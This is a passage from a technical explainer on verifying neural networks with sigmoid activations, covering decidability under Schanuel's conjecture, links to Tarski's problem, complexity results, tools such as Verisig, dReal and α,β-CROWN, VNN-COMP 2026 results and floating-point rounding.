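Clearing denominators and collecting terms turns this into (1 − r)(t − r)² ≥ 0, which is true because r is less than 1.

The same idea works for several first-layer neurons if their weight vectors are linearly independent and the inputs are unrestricted. For instance, the weighted sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can take any pair of real values, so the pair (σ(x₁ + x₂), σ(x₁ − x₂)) can be any point in the open square. Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons. Many image classifiers would meet that condition, but their inputs are not unrestricted, because pixel brightness has a limited range.

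### Bounded inputs

If x must lie between −1 and 1, then s = σ(x) lies between σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 and σ(1) ≈ 0.731. The variable t = e^(−s) then lies between e^(−σ(1)) and e^(−σ(−1)), and the second layer's biases may add powers of e. Nobody has proved that e and e^σ(1) are algebraically independent, so a procedure that eliminates variables and then computes digits might never stop.

We can often avoid these constants by using a slightly larger interval. Take the property

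σ(2s + 1) − σ(s) > 6/25 for every x between −1 and 1.

The property would be false for unrestricted inputs, because the left side approaches 0.231 as x goes to −∞. But s always lies between 1/4 and 3/4, where the left side is never below about 0.245. Since these endpoints are rational, the one-layer procedure proves the property.

In general, a program can test rational intervals slightly larger and slightly smaller than the true range of s. The property is true if it holds on the larger interval and false if it fails on the smaller one. Otherwise the program moves both intervals closer to the true range and tests again. It runs forever only if the property changes between true and false exactly at an endpoint such as s = σ(1). In that case e^σ(1) would be a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are built from rational powers of e, so e^σ(1) and e would be algebraically dependent, which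 Schanuel's conjecture rules out.

An endpoint where wx + b = 0 causes no difficulty, since σ(0) = 1/2. An example is the condition x ≥ 0 for the neuron σ(x).

A third hidden layer brings back the difficult constants even when the input is unrestricted. If the second layer has a single neuron σ(vs + d), its output lies between σ(d) and σ(v + d), and the third layer exponentiates these endpoints.

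### Several first-layer neurons and one input

With one input, two first-layer neurons usually cannot vary independently. As an example, let

y(x) = 2σ(σ(x)) − σ(σ(2x)),

and suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 5/8 for every x ≤ 0. With u = e^(−x), the first layer gives 1/(1 + u) and 1/(1 + u²), and the condition on x becomes u ≥ 1. Writing

E₁ = e^(−1/(1 + u)) and E₂ = e^(−1/(1 + u²)),

we can clear denominators and obtain f ≤ 0, where

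f = 3 + 11E₂ − 13E₁ − 5E₁E₂.

Other networks with two hidden layers and one input lead to similar expressions, which contain u = e^(−x/N) and exponentials of several fractions R₁(u), R₂(u), …, where N is a common denominator of the first layer's weights.

To isolate the zeros of f, an algorithm must tell whether f and its derivative f′ are both zero at the same point. This is possible without assuming a conjecture if there is only one exponential e^(R(u)) and all coefficients are rational, for example when all biases are zero and every second-layer neuron receives a multiple of the same sum. The argument for P(x, e^x) then also applies. A common zero of coprime polynomials in u and e^(R(u)) requires R(u) = 0, which leaves finitely many candidates to check exactly.

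This argument fails with two exponentials, because two equations in the three unknowns u, E₁ and E₂ do not force u to be algebraic. Eliminating E₂ gives candidates for a double zero, but computing digits of E₂ cannot confirm that it has exactly the value needed for f = 0.

In the example, the largest value of y for x ≤ 0 is about 0.622466, near x = −0.077. This is less than 5/8, so computing the maximum to a few digits settles the question. If the threshold were exactly equal to the maximum, f would have a double zero, and no known theorem rules out the maximum being a rational number p.

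Schanuel's conjecture does rule out a maximum equal to p. If the maximum were p, then u, E₁ and E₂ would satisfy two independent equations at that point, so no two of them could be algebraically independent. By the conjecture, 1/(1 + u) and 1/(1 + u²) would then be linearly dependent over the rationals, which would make u algebraic. But then f would be the sum of a non-zero rational constant and multiples of exponentials with non-zero algebraic exponents, which cannot be zero by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem.

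Strzeboński's algorithm for exp-log functions covers all sigmoid networks with one input and any number of layers, but it is guaranteed to stop only if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

### Testing whether two networks are identical

It is easier to determine whether an expression is zero for every input than whether it is zero at one particular input. James Ax proved a version of Schanuel's conjecture for functions, but the conjecture for numbers is still open (*Transcending Algebraic Geometry*, 2026). Ax's theorem implies that if the only constant linear combination of R₁(u), …, Rₙ(u) with rational coefficients is the one with all coefficients zero, then their exponentials satisfy no non-trivial polynomial equation whose coefficients are polynomials in u.

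We can use this to test whether a pair of two-layer networks with one input compute the same function, provided no first-layer weight is zero. We subtract one network's output from the other's and simplify all related exponentials. The difference is zero everywhere exactly when every remaining coefficient is zero. Each first-layer neuron approaches 0 or 1 for large inputs, so the simplification introduces only rational powers of e as new constants. Lindemann's theorem is therefore enough to test the coefficients, without relying on any conjecture.

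### Softmax outputs

A classifier with one hidden layer can lead to the same difficulty as a second hidden layer if it ends with the softmax function, as many classifiers do. Softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities. Bollig defines the probability of class i as e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(zⱼ).

If the scores are weighted sums of sigmoid neurons, asking which class has the highest probability only requires comparing the scores. That is a one-layer question. But with three classes, the first has a probability above 1/2 exactly when

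e^(z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₃ − z₁) < 1.

This condition contains exponentials of the sigmoid neurons' outputs, just as a second hidden layer does.

### Several inputs and Tarski's problem

Root isolation in one variable is no longer enough when there are several inputs and their first-layer outputs depend on each other. *Verisig* points out that Macintyre and Wilkie's conditional algorithm still applies to networks of any depth. The conditions on the inputs and outputs may be any formulas of polynomial arithmetic.

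Isac and colleagues prove that an unconditional procedure for all networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU activations would settle Tarski's problem. NLReLU is the function ln(max(0, z) + 1).

One direction of the proof replaces every neuron by equations with e^x. The other direction has to turn any statement with e^x into network queries, which contain only "there exists". Wilkie's theorem guarantees that a suitable formula exists, but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it. They therefore replace e^x by the function

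e^(1/(1 + x²)).

Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to remove "for all" from formulas with the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). They had also shown that deciding all such formulas would be enough to decide all statements with e^x. The equation y = e^(1/(1 + x²)) is equivalent to (1 + x²) ln y = 1, so the network has to express only logarithms and multiplication, which the four activation functions can do.

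The exponent 1/(1 + x²) always lies between 0 and 1, so even a procedure limited to exponentials of numbers in that range would solve Tarski's problem if it allowed arbitrary polynomial conditions and unbounded variables.

The proof needs NLReLU to define the logarithm. Isac and colleagues want to remove this requirement because few networks use NLReLU. One idea is to combine a procedure for polynomial arithmetic with one for the sigmoid and tanh. The standard Nelson–Oppen method for combining them does not apply directly because both procedures would use addition and comparison.

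The encoding already works with one hidden layer if linear conditions can link the neurons' inputs and outputs. The theorem therefore does not show that two-layer networks are as hard as Tarski's problem when they have only sigmoid neurons and separate conditions on inputs and outputs.

A similar equivalence holds for training, and it does not require NLReLU. In *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) study the problem of deciding whether a network of a given shape has real weights and biases that keep its error on given data below a threshold. They prove that, with sigmoid neurons and neurons that pass their input on unchanged, this problem is equivalent to deciding "there exists" statements with e^x. In verification every weight is fixed, but in training the weights are also unknown, so a network can multiply unknown numbers.

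### Exact ties are the only obstacle on a closed box

Hankala and colleagues also prove that a program can confirm every true "there exists" statement that involves e^x and contains only strict inequalities. A solution to such a statement remains a solution after a small enough change, so if any solution exists, a rational one does too. The program can find it by trying all rational values.

Suppose we want to know whether a network N of any depth satisfies N(x) ≤ p for every input x in a closed box. If the largest output is greater than p, trying rational inputs eventually finds a violation. If it is less than p, repeatedly splitting the box, as dReal does, eventually proves the bound. A program can run both searches at once, and it fails to stop only if the largest output is exactly p.

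Hankala and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether equations make the general problem harder than strict inequalities do for the exponential function. They add that this question is itself equivalent to Tarski's problem.

### Hardness when small errors are allowed

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study robust verification because the decidability of the exact problem for smooth activation functions depends on unproved hypotheses. Robust verification uses a tolerance δ > 0. The answer must be "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within δ of a target region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

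This problem is decidable, but it is NP-complete even if no hidden layer has more than six neurons. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions a program can check quickly, and no one knows a fast method for solving any of them. The result covers the sigmoid, tanh, the Gaussian and many other activation functions. For ReLU networks, Bournez and colleagues prove that even exact verification is NP-complete with at most four neurons per layer.

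The networks in the hardness proofs simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. They store the machine's tape in the digits of their inputs and use further layers to carry out further steps of the computation. The number of layers therefore grows with the problem, so these proofs do not show that networks with exactly two hidden layers are hard to verify.

According to Isac and colleagues, Adrian Wurm had earlier shown that exact verification with Gaussian and arctangent activations is at least as hard as deciding formulas of polynomial arithmetic. This lower bound leaves open whether any algorithm exists.

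Isac and colleagues also show that any combination of linear conditions on the outputs reduces to one question: can a single output reach 0 or more? To combine the conditions a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, for example, they add ReLU neurons that compute

−max(0, −a) − max(0, −b).

This is never positive, and it equals 0 exactly when both conditions hold. For a strict condition a < 0, they add an input ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1 and require −ε − a ≥ 0. The new network is larger by an amount proportional to the length of the property. Allowing a small error in its single output again gives an NP-complete problem.

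### Which cases have an unconditional procedure

All weights and biases in the table are rational. A "conditional" procedure is guaranteed to stop only if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Unless otherwise noted, each property concerns only the outputs, and any conditions on the inputs are linear.

| network and property | procedure | unconditional? |
|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer | substitution, then polynomial arithmetic with a root of e | yes |
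| one hidden layer without biases, one input that the property also uses outside the neurons | procedure for one exponentiated variable | yes |
| one hidden layer and a sigmoid output, with a threshold such as 3/4 | substitution, with ln 3 as a further constant | conditional in general |
| one hidden layer, polynomial conditions linking inputs and outputs | Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm | conditional |
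| two hidden layers, linearly independent first-layer weight vectors, unrestricted inputs | first-layer outputs become the inputs of a one-layer network | yes |
| two hidden layers, one first-layer neuron, bounded inputs | one-layer checks on rational intervals close to the true range | conditional in general |
| two hidden layers without biases, one unrestricted input, all second-layer sums multiples of one sum | root isolation with Lindemann's theorem | yes |
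| two or more hidden layers, one input, no further restrictions | Strzeboński's root isolation | conditional |
| two or more hidden layers, several inputs, no further restrictions | Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm | conditional |
| any number of layers, bounded inputs, tolerance δ | robust verification | yes, but either answer is allowed close to the boundary |

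## How large a network can these procedures handle in practice?

For networks with one hidden layer, the exact procedure is probably practical only up to two inputs and a handful of neurons with simple weights. It is unclear whether anyone has run an exact procedure, such as the one in Redlog, on a trained sigmoid network. The experiments described here use approximations, which can handle far larger networks but cannot settle every question.

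### The size of the polynomial problem

After the substitution for one hidden layer, the polynomial problem has one variable tⱼ for each input and one more for the constant c = e^(−1/N). The problem's degree depends heavily on N, the common denominator of the weights and biases. A weight of 0.137 requires N = 1,000 and produces the power t¹³⁷.

To clear the denominators, we multiply by the product of all the neurons' denominators, so their degrees add. With r neurons, this product can have 2^r terms, one for each subset of the neurons.

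The table shows the effect of weight precision for ten neurons that share one input and have weights of about 0.137. The last column gives the largest change that rounding a weight can make to a neuron's output when the input is between 0 and 1.

| precision of the weights | N | power of t for 0.137 | degree for ten neurons | effect of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one decimal | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.0125 |
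| two decimals | 100 | 14 | 140 | 0.00125 |
| three decimals | 1,000 | 137 | 1,370 | 0.000125 |
| 32-bit floating point | 2²⁵ | 4,596,957 | about 46 million | none |

The last row applies to networks that store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, as many do. The closest such number to 0.137 is 4,596,957/2²⁵. Smaller weights can have larger denominators, up to 2³³ for a weight near 0.001. Rounding the weights keeps the degree manageable but, like altering the biases, loses exact ties.

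For a network with two inputs, 16 neurons and three-decimal weights that average 0.5 in absolute value, the polynomial can have degree 8,000 in each of t₁ and t₂, and up to 65,536 terms. If CAD removes t₂ first, the discriminant can have degree 128 million in t₁.

Polynomial solvers are far from handling such high degrees. In MetiTarski, QEPCAD easily handled bounds of degree 12 but was almost unusable with more than three variables. These results were reported between 2010 and 2013, but even a hundredfold increase in the degree would not be enough here. A network with two inputs, four neurons, and weights and biases that are multiples of 1/2 is closer to what QEPCAD could handle. If its weights average 1 in absolute value, the polynomial has degree 8 in each of t₁ and t₂, and the problem has three variables, t₁, t₂ and c.

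We can avoid the high product degree by giving each neuron's output its own variable. The 16-neuron network would then need 19 variables, whereas Z3 sometimes handled nine variables in MetiTarski's problems.

For a network with a single input, the number of terms matters more than the degree. The Rolle's theorem argument removes one term with each differentiation, so a network with ten neurons needs at most 1,024 functions in the chain, regardless of how many decimals the weights have.

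### A car and a quadrotor

*Verisig* proves a decidability theorem for one hidden layer, but its experiments use networks with at least two hidden layers and a different method. The method relies on the differential equation for the sigmoid. For a fixed number z, the function g(t) = σ(tz) satisfies

g′ = z·g(1 − g).

As a function of t, σ(tz) satisfies a differential equation. It starts at 1/2 when t = 0 and reaches σ(z) when t = 1. Each layer of a network therefore becomes a system of differential equations that runs for one unit of time. The program Flow* computes sets guaranteed to contain all solutions of such equations. Flow* can treat the network and the machine it controls as one system.

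The first test is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. The controller receives the car's position and velocity. It has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons each and a tanh output neuron. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses up to 0.1 points per step, depending on how hard it accelerates. The task is to prove that the car scores at least 90 whenever it starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4.

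*Verisig* splits this range into 13 intervals, because the controller behaves very differently from different starting points. Flow* verified 12 of them in 465 to 1,424 seconds each, about three hours in total. Each proof covers up to 112 steps of the car's motion, with a new evaluation of the network at every step. The proof failed for positions between −0.6 and −0.59, and a run from −0.6 then scored only 88, so the property is false there.

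In the second test, a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, has to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path. Its controller has six inputs and two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons. Flow* verified all 16 sets of starting positions, in 647 to 3,534 seconds each. The controller chooses among eight fixed actions, so Flow* has to follow every sequence of choices that might occur over 30 steps.

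A further experiment, without the car, measured how running time grows with network size. The networks had two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons. With Flow*, the running time grew linearly with the number of layers. The alternative method approximated each sigmoid by about 100 straight pieces and gave the problem to an optimiser. It was faster for small networks and for large ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

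*Verisig* also considered dReach, which, like dReal, works with a tolerance δ, but found that it could not handle more than a few dozen variables. (The printed sentence lacks the "not", but the context requires it.) A layer of 16 neurons needs 32 variables in this encoding.

If Flow* verifies a property, the property holds for the mathematical model of the network and the machine. If Flow* can't verify it, the sets it computed may have been too large, so a separate search for a counterexample is necessary.

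### Straight lines in place of sigmoids

Many current verifiers use linear bound propagation. For each neuron, they compute an interval that contains all the values it can receive. On that interval, they bound the activation function with one straight line below its graph and another above it. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the inputs that bound the network's output from below and above.

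We can try this on the earlier property σ(2x + 1) − σ(x) > 1/5 for x between 0 and 1. For positive arguments the sigmoid's graph curves downwards, so a line between two of its points lies below it and a tangent lies above it. This gives

σ(2x + 1) ≥ 0.7310 + 0.2215x and σ(x) ≤ 0.5 + 0.25x.

The difference is therefore at least 0.2310 − 0.0285x, which is never below 0.2025 on this interval. This proves the property without eliminating any variables. Interval arithmetic would give only the lower bound σ(1) − σ(1) = 0.

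If the threshold were 0.22, these lines would not be close enough to the graphs to prove that the minimum exceeds it, although the true minimum is about 0.2215. A verifier would then split the interval and draw new lines on each piece. Cutting at 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 raises the lower bound to about 0.2208, which is enough. If the threshold were exactly the minimum, σ(3) − σ(1), the splitting would never finish.

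### Barrier functions: linear bounds against dReal

Neural networks can also serve as safety certificates for machines. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state of the machine. Every state with B ≥ 0 must be safe, and from each such state, some permitted control must keep B ≥ 0. The second condition involves the derivative of B, so if B is a network, the formula also contains the derivatives of its neurons.

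*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) trains a network with one program and uses dReal to search for states that violate the barrier certificate conditions. The program then trains the network further on those states. Some of them may count as violations only because of dReal's tolerance, but training can continue anyway.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues extended linear bounds to the derivatives of a network in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). They compared their method with dReal on identical tanh networks. The systems studied include some with two state variables and a cart balancing a pole, which has four.

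| neurons in each hidden layer | linear bounds: time | regions examined | dReal: time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no result given |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result given |

The method based on linear bounds proved that all six networks are valid barrier functions. It was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two networks that dReal could also verify. Part of this speedup may come from the graphics card, which lets the method process many regions at once.

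The number of neurons doesn't predict the difficulty well. The slowest network has 128 hidden neurons, while the one with 512 took less than a tenth as long. Vertovec and colleagues found that most splitting happens where the network's output or the condition on its derivative is close to zero.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers run on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting. In the main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

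Most of the networks use ReLU. Four of the 24 benchmarks in the main track also contain sigmoids:

- Dist Shift joins a network that distorts images of handwritten digits to one that classifies them. The networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters, and the task is to prove that a whole range of distortions leaves the classification correct.
- NN4Sys contains networks for databases and video streaming, with up to 37 million parameters and between 1 and 308 inputs.
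- Yolo tests whether a simplified object detector still finds an object when the image changes slightly.
- ml4acopf concerns electricity grids. Its trained part uses only ReLU, and the sigmoids occur in a second part that measures how badly a prediction violates physical and technical limits.

For comparison, the car controller in *Verisig* has 337 weights and biases. The overall scores do not show how well the verifiers did on the four benchmarks with sigmoids, so the 94% mainly measures performance on ReLU networks.

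### How far to trust an answer

A proof by linear bounds is valid for every input in the given region, provided the bounds and the program are correct. If no proof is found, the property may still hold. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) states that the verifier PyRAT always computes valid bounds, but is guaranteed to reach an answer, given enough time, only for ReLU networks.

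Some entrants do not always prove the properties they report as holding. SobolBox, for example, may report that a property holds after only testing many inputs. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

Even verifiers that aim for proofs make mistakes. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, 955 for Agate, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they may not notice a false proof unless another program finds a counterexample. Their long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

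### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All the procedures in the earlier sections treat a network as a function of real numbers. The program that runs the network rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function.

For example, σ(x) < 1 for every real x. But in 32-bit arithmetic, e^(−17) is so small that adding it to 1 gives exactly 1, so the program computes σ(17) = 1/1 = 1 and violates the property.

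The order of operations also affects the result. If a program adds 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, each addition rounds to 1. If it adds the small numbers first, the sum is 1 + 2⁻²³. Two programs can therefore run the same network on the same input and get different outputs.

Rounding also affects the verifiers. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding may make a mathematically correct bound slightly wrong. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, which usually means that it rounds its bounds in the safe direction. They do not make this claim for graphics cards.

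Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions on the inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues point out that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could then both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its conditions exactly, and a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime computes the output. If the output misses its condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the verifier that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a verifier that claims a proof.

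We can transfer a proof from real numbers to a program by bounding the program's rounding error and proving that the property holds by a larger margin. For σ(2x + 1) − σ(x) > 1/5, the margin is about 0.02. The rounding error of such a short calculation is around 10⁻⁷ if the program's exponential function is accurate, so the program also satisfies the property. The proof that σ(x + 1) + σ(−x − 1) ≤ 1 for all real x leaves no margin because the sum always equals 1, so it does not guarantee that the computed sum never exceeds 1.

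A network with a single 32-bit input can be checked more directly by running the program on every input between 0 and 1, since there are only about 1.07 billion of them. This settles the question for that program on that machine, including all rounding. With two inputs there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, which is too many to try.
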